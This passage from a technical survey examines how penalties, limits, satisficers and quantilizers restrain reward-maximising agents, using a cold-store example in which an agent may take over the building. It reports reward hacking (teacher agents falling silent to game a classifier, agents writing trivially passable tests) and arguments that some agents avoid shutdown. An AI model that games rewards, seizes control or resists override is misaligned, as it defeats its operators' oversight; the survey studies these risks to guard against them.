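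The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tends to reply to silence with silence and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which let it fit more rewarded turns into the conversation. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

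A budget of 10 nats is less strict than it sounds, because it allows a policy to always do something the reference policy does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent had probably moved further from the human data than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent even though the divergence per word was lower, so developers should watch the total divergence.

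The experiment shows that an agent can steer a predictor into a simple pattern and then stay there with little penalty. It also shows that a reference policy that talks all the time doesn't prevent an agent from becoming inactive. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the operators and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns to it. If three models assign a takeover probabilities of 0, 1% and 3%, the cautious imitator uses 0, whereas an ordinary imitator would use some average. When the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the set contains the correct model, any limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict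 as the same limit on divergence from the operators. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at a practical scale.

Changing the measure of distance can also make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy.

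### Charging for the situations the agent reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, change the penalty in two ways. They compare the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions, and they use a measure that penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does.

The first change matters for tasks with many steps. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. To detect this, Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with earlier steps counting for more.

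Their measure of the difference is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Write m for the agent's occupancy measure and m₀ for the reference policy's. Then

χ² = the average of m/m₀ − 1 over the states and actions the agent visits

In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that reaches scores above 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a χ² divergence of about 100,000. For a policy that reaches scores above 100,000, the χ² divergence rises to about 10 million, so a χ² penalty increases as the agent pursues more extreme scores.

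Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive for the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They then prove that

true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The theorem applies only to agents that never do anything the reference policy has no chance of doing. The designer can maximise the right-hand side by subtracting σ′√(1 − r²) × √χ² from the average proxy reward. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

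The cold store involves a single choice, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each option. The correlation between the proxy score and the true value is only 0.19, because of the rare takeovers. With the weight the theorem recommends, the agent adjusts the thermostat 76% of the time, rebuilds the controller 21% of the time and takes over 2.8% of the time. Its average true value is 5.1, compared with 3.0 for the reference policy and 3.6 for the best KL penalty. The theorem guarantees a gain of 1.1 over the reference policy, and the actual gain is 2.1. The χ² penalty does better than the KL penalty because it increases an option's probability in proportion to its score, whereas the KL penalty increases it exponentially. But the agent still takes over more often than the reference policy does, and owners who can't accept even a rare takeover would reject both.

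Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, lockdown policy during a pandemic, the insulin task and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty learned to block the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The results below are medians of the true reward over five runs, and higher is better:

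| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst behaviour in all four tasks but hardly improved on the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The χ² penalty did better in all four. Each figure is for the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, as in the gridworld tests by Krakovna and colleagues.

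The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, so switching to the occupancy penalty has no benefit there. They differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

The agent also has to estimate the occupancy measure with another neural network, and the estimate can be inaccurate. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained by this method still reached some situations that the reference policy never did, because the estimating network had too little training. Training it more reduced the problem. They also propose training the agent against whichever true reward would be worst for it among all those with the assumed correlation, which raised worst-case performance in their tests. But the designer still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues say there is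 no principled way to do so.

### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Even a better measure of distance from the reference policy does not measure harm. The silent teacher stayed within 10 nats of its reference policy and was bad at its job. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to summarise text. It diverged from its reference policy by 114 nats and wrote better summaries than the reference policy did.

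They achieved this by changing the reward model. A pessimistic reward model gives low scores where the evidence is thin. To train one, Xu and colleagues repeatedly sampled 64 summaries, took the one that the reward model liked best, and lowered its score relative to summaries from the reference policy. At the same time, the reward model still had to predict the recorded human preferences, so it couldn't mark everything down. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the resulting policies' summaries to human ones, with the divergence in brackets:

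| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

Removing the penalty made the results much worse with an ordinary reward model but improved them with the pessimistic one. This shows that a large departure from the reference policy can be harmless when the reward is trustworthy. It doesn't show that pessimism produces better summaries, since the best result in each row is about the same, and the models had only a billion parameters. The agent in the lower right-hand cell, trained with the pessimistic reward model and no penalty, maximises its score as far as training allows, and all its caution comes from how that score is calculated.

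*GARDO* keeps the KL penalty but applies it only to images that the main reward model ranks suspiciously high compared with two other reward models. In the reported experiments, penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking. The method depends on the other two models not sharing the main one's mistakes.

Restraint can also depend on what an overseer understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Letting AlphaGo play moves that experts didn't understand was safe because its reward, winning, was exactly right. If the reward is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and an overseer can't tell which from its strangeness alone. Conversely, a harmful plan may consist of steps that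 each look fairly ordinary.

MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The forecast must not draw on what happened afterwards, so training can't reinforce a plan merely because it led to a high reward later. In one test, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

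Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and that it gives up good strategies the overseer can't recognise. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes do limited damage.

### Current training recipes

The KL penalty is no longer standard everywhere. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks where a program can check the answer, while the developers of Kimi kept it to stabilise training. The penalty slows learning, and it is less needed when the checker is reliable.

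Some developers keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. Ackermann and colleagues find that this often improves results. But they calculate that if each round reaches its best policy, i rounds with weight β produce the same policy as a single round with weight β/i. In the cold store, five rounds at β = 5 are equivalent to one at β = 1, so the chance of a takeover rises from 3% to 34% although the penalty has the same weight in every round.

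Their own proposal, gradient regularisation, has no reference policy. It subtracts

γ × (the length of the gradient)²

from the objective, where the gradient describes how steeply the average score changes as training adjusts the network's parameters, and γ is a weight. This steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the network barely affect the score. The idea is that reward hacks often depend on narrow quirks of the reward model and therefore sit on sharp peaks. In their experiments, the gradient did grow as hacking began.

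They compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models. The first column below shows how often a judge model preferred the responses to reference answers, and the others show accuracy on school mathematics problems. For the last two columns, a small language model acted as the judge that set the reward during training, and the trained model could fool it, for instance with extra brackets.

| | General instructions (3 billion parameters) | Maths, program checks answers (0.5 billion) | Maths, model judges (0.5 billion) | Maths, model judges (1.5 billion) |
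|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The second column supports dropping the KL penalty when a program checks the answers, since accuracy was lower with the penalty than without it. The last column shows that dropping it is dangerous when the reward is easy to fool. Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases, but these are small models and the method needs testing on larger ones.

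Ackermann and colleagues assume in their theory that actions vary continuously, which isn't true of words. They also warn that gradient regularisation could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. For a designer who wants restraint, this warning matters more than the scores, because a takeover that reliably keeps the warehouse cold might still score well after small changes to the network, and gradient regularisation would then not discourage it.

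## Testing whether a penalised objective is still reward maximisation

Penalising an agent for its actions, its effects or its departures from a reference policy changes the quantity that training tries to increase. Two tests help to determine whether it also changes the kind of objective. The rewriting test checks whether some Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step, ranks all policies in the same order as the penalised objective. If one does, the penalty has only produced another ordinary reward. The search test checks whether the agent, or the algorithm that trains it, still searches for whatever scores highest. The tests can give different results, because a program can search for the maximum of a quantity that isn't a reward.

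*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains why the rewriting test should compare whole rankings of policies and not just the best ones. Training on a hard task almost never finds the best policy, so in practice what matters is how the objective ranks the imperfect policies it does find.

### The reward hypothesis and its five axioms

Sutton and Barto's claim that every goal amounts to maximising an expected total reward is known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what this assumes. They start from someone's preferences between histories, where a history lists everything the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward fits these preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four of the axioms come from the theory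 of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth is new. In terms of the cold store, they are:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. "They can't be compared" is not an allowed answer.
2. Transitivity: a designer who prefers adjusting the thermostat to waiting, and waiting to taking over the building, also prefers adjusting to taking over.
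3. Independence: a designer who prefers adjusting to rebuilding also prefers a coin toss between adjusting and waiting to a coin toss between rebuilding and waiting. Mixing the same third option into both sides never reverses a preference.
4. Continuity: if adjusting is better than waiting and waiting is better than taking over, then some gamble between adjusting and taking over is exactly as good as waiting.
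5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed number from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step. An earlier event can make later differences matter less, but it can't reverse them.

Continuity is a demanding condition because it excludes owners who would refuse any chance of a takeover, however small. No reward with finite values can express their preference. The owners of the cold store value adjusting the thermostat at 8, waiting at 0 and a takeover at −100. If they judge gambles by their average value, they satisfy continuity, because they are indifferent between waiting and a gamble with a 7.4% chance of a takeover and a 92.6% chance of adjusting the thermostat.

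The first four axioms already guarantee a utility u for whole histories. One could then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises u, but that amount may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence and gives

u(a step, then a history) = r(the step) + γ(the step) × u(the history)

which is the usual discounted total, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

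A designer who writes down a Markov reward therefore accepts all five axioms, knowingly or not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that two are controversial. Completeness rules out the view that some values, such as happiness and justice, have no common scale. Independence conflicts with how people choose in the Allais paradox. Many prefer a sure prize to a gamble with a higher average payout, but choose the gamble once both options carry the same large added chance of winning nothing. The paper proposes remaining open to other ways of describing goals, not giving up rewards.

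### Penalties that are ordinary rewards

A penalty on each action passes the rewriting test because the task reward minus the penalty still depends only on the latest step. This agrees with a theorem by Skalse and Abate. If a single Markov reward ranks policies in the same way as an objective that combines several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. The penalised objective is a weighted sum of the task reward and a second reward of −1 per action.

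Whether an objective with an impact penalty is still reward maximisation depends on what the state includes. Suppose a room sometimes starts with a whole vase and sometimes with a broken one, and the agent loses a point at every step on which the vase is in worse condition than at the start. If the vase is now broken, the current state doesn't determine whether the agent should lose a point. The designer can solve this by adding to the state whether the vase was whole at the start, so that the penalty depends only on the latest step.

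The stepwise baseline needs no such addition, because it compares acting with doing nothing from the latest state. For a baseline in which the agent never acted, adding a count of the steps so far to the state is enough if nothing happens by chance and the agent always starts in the same state. If chance plays a part, the state must also record how the relevant chance events turned out, such as whether the customer came in for the sushi, unless the penalty uses an average over the possibilities.

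Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* why such a record can matter. One of their examples of a task that no Markov reward can express can be adapted into a rule about restraint. Suppose an agent works for two days, and the designer wants it to intervene on exactly one of them, no matter which. If the state shows only which day it is, the total reward is the sum of two numbers, each depending only on what the agent does that day. The totals for "both days" and "neither day" therefore have the same sum as the totals for "first day only" and "second day only". If the last two each earn the maximum, the first two must as well. Once the state also records whether the agent has already intervened, a reward can distinguish the four cases.

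In a small environment, a designer can automate this part of the test. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

The rewriting test is informative only if the record added to the state is small. If the state contains the entire history, a reward can express any preferences that obey the first four axioms, but a real agent could not store such a state or learn much from it, because it would never be in the same state twice.

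Penalties on lost options raise a further difficulty. Skalse and Abate introduce "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent *could* do as well as what it does, such as always remaining able to return to the starting state. They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such tasks. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are both modal, and they pass the rewriting test only because the designer works out in advance, for one environment, what the agent could still achieve from each state. If someone then fits a lock to a door that used to open freely, the agent has fewer options from the same state, and the old penalties are wrong.

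### A limit instead of a charge

Instead of charging for intervention, a designer can limit it. The agent might have to earn as much task reward as possible while intervening no more than once on average. Bowling and colleagues use a small example with two actions and two steps to show that limits of this type break both independence and continuity. With invented numbers for the two-day agent, it works as follows:

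| Course of action | Interventions | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene on both days | 2 | 10 |
| Intervene on one day | 1 | 4 |
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 |

Intervening on both days exceeds the limit, so intervening once ranks above it. If a fair coin flip determines whether the agent intervenes once or never, it averages half an intervention and a reward of 2. If the flip determines whether it intervenes twice or never, it averages one intervention, which is within the limit, and a reward of 5. The second gamble therefore ranks above the first, even though both mix in the same option with the same probability, so the objective violates independence.

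The ranking from best to worst is one intervention, none, and two. Continuity therefore requires some gamble between one intervention and two to be exactly as good as none. But one intervention already reaches the limit, so even a tiny chance of two exceeds it and makes the gamble worse than doing nothing. With no chance of two, the gamble is strictly better than doing nothing, so no gamble is exactly as good and continuity fails.

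Skalse and Abate prove that if the goal is to reach a threshold on one reward and then maximise another, no Markov reward ranks policies correctly except in degenerate cases. In these cases, every policy meets the threshold, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The best policy under the two-day limit is the coin toss, with an average reward of 5, so an owner who asked for at most one intervention on average will get two half the time. If this is unacceptable, the designer should limit the number of interventions in each run instead of the average across runs. The state then records how many times the agent has intervened, and the agent can no longer intervene once it has used up its allowance. This is an ordinary reward problem with fewer available actions, so it passes the rewriting test.

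### How a limit and a charge are linked

Limits and charges are closely related. To maximise task reward with at most k actions on average, one can study

expected task reward − μ × (expected number of actions − k)

where μ is a Lagrange multiplier. Because μk is a constant, the policy that maximises this expression for a given μ is also the best policy for an agent that pays μ per action. When the limit actually constrains the agent, the right μ is the extra task reward that a slightly higher limit would bring, per additional action.

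In the cold store, a penalty often leads to the same policy as a limit on the number of actions. With a limit of one action, the agent's best policy is to adjust the thermostat, and any penalty between 0.5 and 8 leads to the same choice. With a limit of five, the best policy is to rebuild the controller, as it is under any penalty between 0.133 and 0.5.

With a limit of two actions, charging for each action no longer reliably produces the same policy as the limit. The best policy is to rebuild a quarter of the time and adjust otherwise, which uses two actions on average and earns 8.5. The multiplier is 0.5, because raising the limit from one action to five raises the reward from 8 to 10. But an agent that pays 0.5 per action scores 7.5 whether it adjusts or rebuilds, so it has no reason to rebuild exactly a quarter of the time. It always rebuilds, using five actions, if the charge is slightly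 lower, and always adjusts if the charge is slightly higher. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that knowing the right multiplier isn't always enough to recover the solution.

The link can also fail for an agent that never randomises. Within the two-day limit, such an agent does best by intervening once. With a penalty of c per intervention, it scores 10 − 2c for intervening twice, 4 − c for intervening once and 0 for not intervening. Intervening twice scores highest if c is below 5, and not intervening scores highest if c is above 5, so no value of c makes intervening once the best choice.

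A limit also caps how often the agent can take over, however high a takeover's proxy score. A takeover needs 20 actions, so an agent limited to one action on average can take over at most 5% of the time. Under a charge, a high enough proxy score makes the agent take over every time. A 5% cap is still a poor guarantee when each takeover leaves the owners 100 worse off, but the designer can calculate it without knowing how wrong the proxy is.

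### Why a KL penalty is not a reward

The KL penalty fails the rewriting test even when an agent makes a single choice between two actions. Suppose both actions have a reward of 0 and the reference policy takes each with probability 1/2. An agent that does the same has no divergence from the reference policy and scores 0. An agent that always takes the same action has a divergence of log 2, so it scores about −0.69β.

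A Markov reward would give the two actions some numbers r₁ and r₂. An agent that takes the first action with probability q would then receive on average

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂

which always lies between r₁ and r₂. No choice of numbers can therefore rank the coin toss above both actions. The penalised objective breaks the independence axiom, because it is indifferent between the two actions but strictly prefers a mixture of them.

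The same thing happens in the cold store. With β = 5, the best single option is to adjust the thermostat every time, which scores 3.4 after the penalty, compared with 5.9 for the best mixture. A Markov reward could make that mixture optimal only by giving all four options the same score, which would make taking over the building every time optimal too.

Adding more records to the state doesn't turn a KL penalty into an ordinary reward, because the penalty depends on how likely the agent was to do things it didn't do. Two agents may both adjust the thermostat, one because it always does and the other because of a random draw. Their histories are identical, but their KL penalties differ. An impact penalty instead depends on what happened, or on what would have happened under some baseline.

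*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) puts this result in the context of a broader comparison. It compares 17 ways of stating an objective, checking for each ordered pair whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. One of the 17, regularised reinforcement learning, subtracts a function of the agent's action probabilities from each reward. This covers a KL penalty if the reference policy is the same in every state. Regularised reinforcement learning can express every ranking that a Markov reward can, as well as some that a Markov reward can't.

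Another of the 17 formalisms, the reward machine, gives the reward the finite memory that an impact penalty with an enlarged state requires. Regularised objectives and reward machines can each express rankings that the other can't, so KL penalties and remembered baselines extend what ordinary rewards can express in different ways. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 are too hard to optimise in general. They also ask whether objectives that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms offer much benefit, if those axioms describe reasonable preferences.

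That question is less troubling for a KL penalty than for a statement of what the designer wants. The owners of the cold store don't value randomness for its own sake. The designer adds the penalty because the proxy is unreliable, so the training objective can contain a strange preference that nobody holds.

### A game against a changing reward

Algorithms built for rewards may still work on an objective that is not a reward. Zahavy and colleagues study objectives that minimise a convex function of the agent's occupancy measure, meaning that mixing two ways of behaving never gives a higher value than the average of their separate values. Their examples include KL divergences between occupancy measures and limits on expected totals. The χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues is also convex in the occupancy measure.

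They turn such a problem into a game between two players. In each round, one player sets a reward for every state and action, and the other, the agent, maximises that reward in the ordinary way. The first player then looks at the agent's average behaviour so far and lowers the reward for whatever the agent has been doing too much of.

In the example with two actions and β = 1, suppose the agent has taken the first action in 75% of the rounds. Apart from a constant shared by both actions, the next reward is log(0.5/0.75) = −0.41 for the first action and log(0.5/0.25) = 0.69 for the second. The agent therefore takes the second action, whose reward then falls. In each round the agent chooses the higher-reward action with certainty, but the average of its choices over all rounds approaches an even mixture. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with suitable algorithms for both players, the error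 shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K after K rounds.

When the agent's actions are limited, the player who sets the reward controls the penalty for each action and raises it whenever the agent exceeds the limit. In the cold store, with a limit of two actions, the penalty settles near 0.5 and the agent rebuilds in about a quarter of the rounds. Overman and Bayati's rule for adjusting the penalty weight after each violation works in much the same way.

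So ordinary reward maximisation is enough to solve these problems, as long as the reward keeps changing. The solution is the average of the policies, not the last one, so a designer who stops the game and deploys the latest policy may get an agent that rebuilds the controller every time.

### The agent still searches for a maximum

The search test gives a more uniform result, because each of these objectives assigns a number J to every policy and is solved by finding a permitted policy with the highest J. For an action cost or an impact penalty, J is the expected total of the reduced reward. For a KL or χ² penalty, it is the expected reward minus a divergence. Under a limit, J is the task reward alone, and the search covers only the policies that respect the limit. The game is also a way of finding a maximum, although not by searching for it directly in any single round.

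Much of this search usually happens during training, and the finished network may not search itself. But the same is true of a network trained without a penalty, so this is no reason to think the penalty removed the search.

The tests give conflicting results for the KL case, which can be read in two ways. On one reading, the objective differs in kind from reward maximisation, because maximising it is the same as matching a target policy, p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the penalised score of a policy p equals β × log Z − β × KL(p; p\*), where the first term is the target's own score. Any departure from p\* therefore lowers the penalised score, even if it raises the proxy score. In the cold store with β = 5, taking over every time has the highest proxy score, but it scores −11.0 after the penalty, compared with 5.9 for the target.

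*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes the target as an updated belief, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same description to training on human preferences and on answers that a program can check. It adds that practical algorithms often optimise an approximation to this objective, so the exact formula shows what training aims at but does not describe every trained model.

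An agent can also follow the best policy without looking for the best option, which further supports this reading. It draws an option from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp((score − M)/β), where M is the highest possible score. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the cold store with β = 5, the agent always accepts a takeover when it draws one, and it accepts rebuilding 67% of the time, adjusting 45% and waiting 9%. This produces exactly the mixture that maximises the penalised objective, although the agent never compares two options.

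On the other reading, the structure is the same as before and only the score is new. The objective becomes an ordinary Markov reward if one treats the choice of probabilities as the action. In each state, the agent picks a set of probabilities p, and receives the average reward under p minus β times its divergence from the reference policy. This reward depends only on the latest state and the latest choice, so the failure of the rewriting test comes partly from how one describes an action. (The trick doesn't work for the χ² penalty on occupancy, which depends on the agent's behaviour over the whole run.)

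This second reading is more useful to a designer worried about errors in the proxy, because a search for the highest J still favours those errors. With β = 5, the best mixture in the cold store includes a 3.4% chance of a takeover. If the designer forbids takeovers and the agent uses the best mixture of the other three options, the score falls from 5.90 to 5.73. Occasional takeovers therefore raise the score by 0.17, and a thorough search will find that gain. Matching a target is safe only if the target is safe, and this target depends partly on the proxy.

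One could instead forbid an agent to maximise any function of what happens in the world but allow it to maximise functions of its own policy, such as the policy's randomness. This rule would allow a KL penalty alone but not the full objective, because the full objective also includes the expected task reward, which depends on what happens in the world.

### Does everything maximise something?

A sceptic may object that both tests are uninformative, since any behaviour, even a bottle cap's, maximises some function. This is partly right. Skalse and Abate note that every policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some Markov reward, such as one that gives 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other. By this standard, an agent that adjusts the thermostat every morning, regardless of the temperature, is a reward maximiser.

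The rewriting test avoids the objection by requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly. The sceptic's reward makes the chosen policy best, but it usually ranks the others wrongly. For example, a reward built to make "adjust the thermostat" optimal gives the same reward for waiting as for taking over the building. It would be useless for training, because an agent that hasn't yet learned to adjust the thermostat would have no reason to prefer waiting to a takeover.

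The search test avoids the objection because it concerns the algorithm that makes the choice. A maximiser's algorithm needs a function to search before it can choose. The sceptic looks at the choice first and then writes down a function that fits it, but nothing in the agent uses that function.

In principle, one can check this by changing the scores. If someone lowers the takeover's proxy score from 12 to 9, a plain maximiser in the cold store switches to rebuilding the controller, which now has the highest score. The agent that adjusts the thermostat every morning keeps doing so, because it never used the scores. This check requires access to the agent's workings, or at least to its inputs, and a large neural network may not store the scores in any single place. The definition is still meaningful even if it is hard to apply to a particular network.

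The table gives the result of each test for the main penalties and limits. It includes gradient regularisation, which fails the rewriting test in a different way. It penalises a property of the network's parameters, so two networks that behave identically can receive different scores. The objective therefore doesn't rank policies at all.

| Penalty or limit | Can a Markov reward replace it? | Does something still search for the highest score? |
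|---|---|---|
| Charge per action | Yes | Yes |
| Impact penalty, stepwise baseline | Yes, in a known environment | Yes |
| Impact penalty, baseline of never having acted | Yes, if the state records enough to calculate the baseline | Yes |
| Limit on interventions in every run | Yes, if the state counts them | Yes, among the actions that remain |
| Limit on average interventions | No, except in degenerate cases | Yes, among policies within the limit |
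| KL penalty on actions | No, unless choosing probabilities counts as the action | Yes in training, though an agent can follow the best policy by sampling |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | No | Yes, over policies |
| Gradient regularisation | No | Yes, over network parameters |

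## Choosing actions without seeking the highest score

Penalties and limits change the score or the set of permitted policies, but they still involve searching for a maximum. A designer can instead keep the score and change how the agent uses it. A satisficer accepts any option that scores well enough. A quantilizer picks at random from the higher-scoring portion of the actions a reference policy might take. An agent with an aspiration tries to hit a target score and gains nothing by exceeding it. All three rules remove the automatic preference for the highest score, but none, as usually stated, stops the agent in the cold store from taking over the building.

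### Accepting anything good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't compare every option. A satisficer sets a threshold, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) points out that service agreements also usually set a minimum level of performance, so a supplier can meet the agreement without achieving the best possible result.

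Suppose the owners of the cold store need a proxy score of 8 to keep the stock fresh. Adjusting the thermostat, rebuilding the controller and taking over the building all qualify, and the threshold doesn't settle which of them the agent should choose. The result depends on how it breaks the tie:

| Choice among the acceptable options | What the agent does | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy score | Takes over | −100 |
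| First one found, searching in random order | Each with probability 1/3 | −27.7 |
| Draw from the reference policy until one qualifies | Adjusts 80%, rebuilds 18%, takes over 2% | 6.0 |
| Fewest actions | Adjusts | 8 |

Choosing the acceptable option with the fewest actions gives the best result here, but it reintroduces minimisation. The agent therefore takes over the building if the task lasts long enough, as does an agent penalised for each action.

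Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, regards this gap as the real problem with satisficers. He imagines an agent that can meet its goal by pressing a button within the next minute. The agent could simply do that, but it would also satisfy the goal if it first wrote an enormous novel, sent out a second agent to transform the universe, or turned itself into a maximiser, as long as somebody or something pressed the button in time. The rule doesn't define the "minimum" that people picture a satisficer doing, so the designer has to add that restraint separately.

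Choosing at random among the acceptable options isn't neutral about shutdown either. Suppose an agent can bring about four outcomes, one of which requires it to let people switch it off. Two of the four are acceptable, and it picks one of them at random. Averaged over every way of choosing which two are acceptable, the agent avoids being switched off 75% of the time, because three of the four outcomes require it to keep running. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that capable agents have a reason to treat human override as a drawback whatever their goal. It exempts agents that stop at a threshold, but narrows the exemption because Turner and Tadepalli have shown that arguments of this kind apply to some decision rules that don't maximise.

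### Where to put the threshold

A threshold of 8 at least allows a harmless choice, but at 11 taking over is the only acceptable option, so a satisficer does exactly what a maximiser does. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, define the optimal threshold as the midpoint between the best and second-best expected rewards, which is 11 in the cold store. Their aim is to quickly find the option with the highest expected reward, which a designer who distrusts the proxy should mostly want to avoid.

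They study a satisficer that learns by trial and error. It values each option at

(share of past trials) × (average score − threshold)

and takes the option with the highest value. Suppose the threshold in the cold store is 7. After 90 trials of adjusting and 5 each of rebuilding and taking over, the values are 0.9, 0.15 and 0.25, so the agent keeps adjusting. After 60, 20 and 20 trials, they are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, and it takes over. Habit favours the familiar option, but a larger surplus over the threshold still counts in an option's favour.

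If no option reaches the threshold, the values are all negative and the formula makes the agent choose the option it has tried least. Shinriki and colleagues show that the agent then never stops exploring. With a threshold of 15, the agent in the cold store would keep rotating through all four options and take over in about 45% of its trials. In simulations with simple random payouts, Shinriki and colleagues reduced the losses by adjusting the threshold based on the evidence.

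Turning the threshold into a score is also risky. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalises Simon's idea as a function that equals 1 for results above the threshold and 0 for the rest. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function maximises its chance of success. Suppose adjusting keeps the store cold enough on 95% of days, rebuilding on 98% and taking over on 99.9%. The maximiser takes over because doing so succeeds 1.9 percentage points more often than rebuilding. A satisficer that accepts any option with at least a 95% chance of success doesn't have this reason to take over, but it still needs a way to choose among the three.

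### Drawing from the best part of a reference policy

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a more precise form of satisficing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the rule as picking a random action from the top n% of some distribution, ranked by expected score. The distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. In the terms used here, the agent

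1. ranks the reference policy's options by proxy score,
2. keeps the best of them until they make up a fraction q of the reference policy's total probability, and
3. draws one in proportion to the probability it has kept for each.

With q = 0.1, the agent keeps taking over (1%) and rebuilding (9%). Together these make up the best tenth, so it takes over 10% of the time and rebuilds 90% of the time. Other values of q give these results:

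| q | Wait | Adjust | Rebuild | Take over | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% | 18% | 2% | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 10.2 | −1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12 | −100 |

At q = 1 the quantilizer copies the reference policy, and at q = 0.01 it does what the maximiser does. The best setting, q = 0.5, gives a higher true value than the best KL penalty (3.6) or the recommended χ² penalty (5.1), but identifying it requires knowing the true values.

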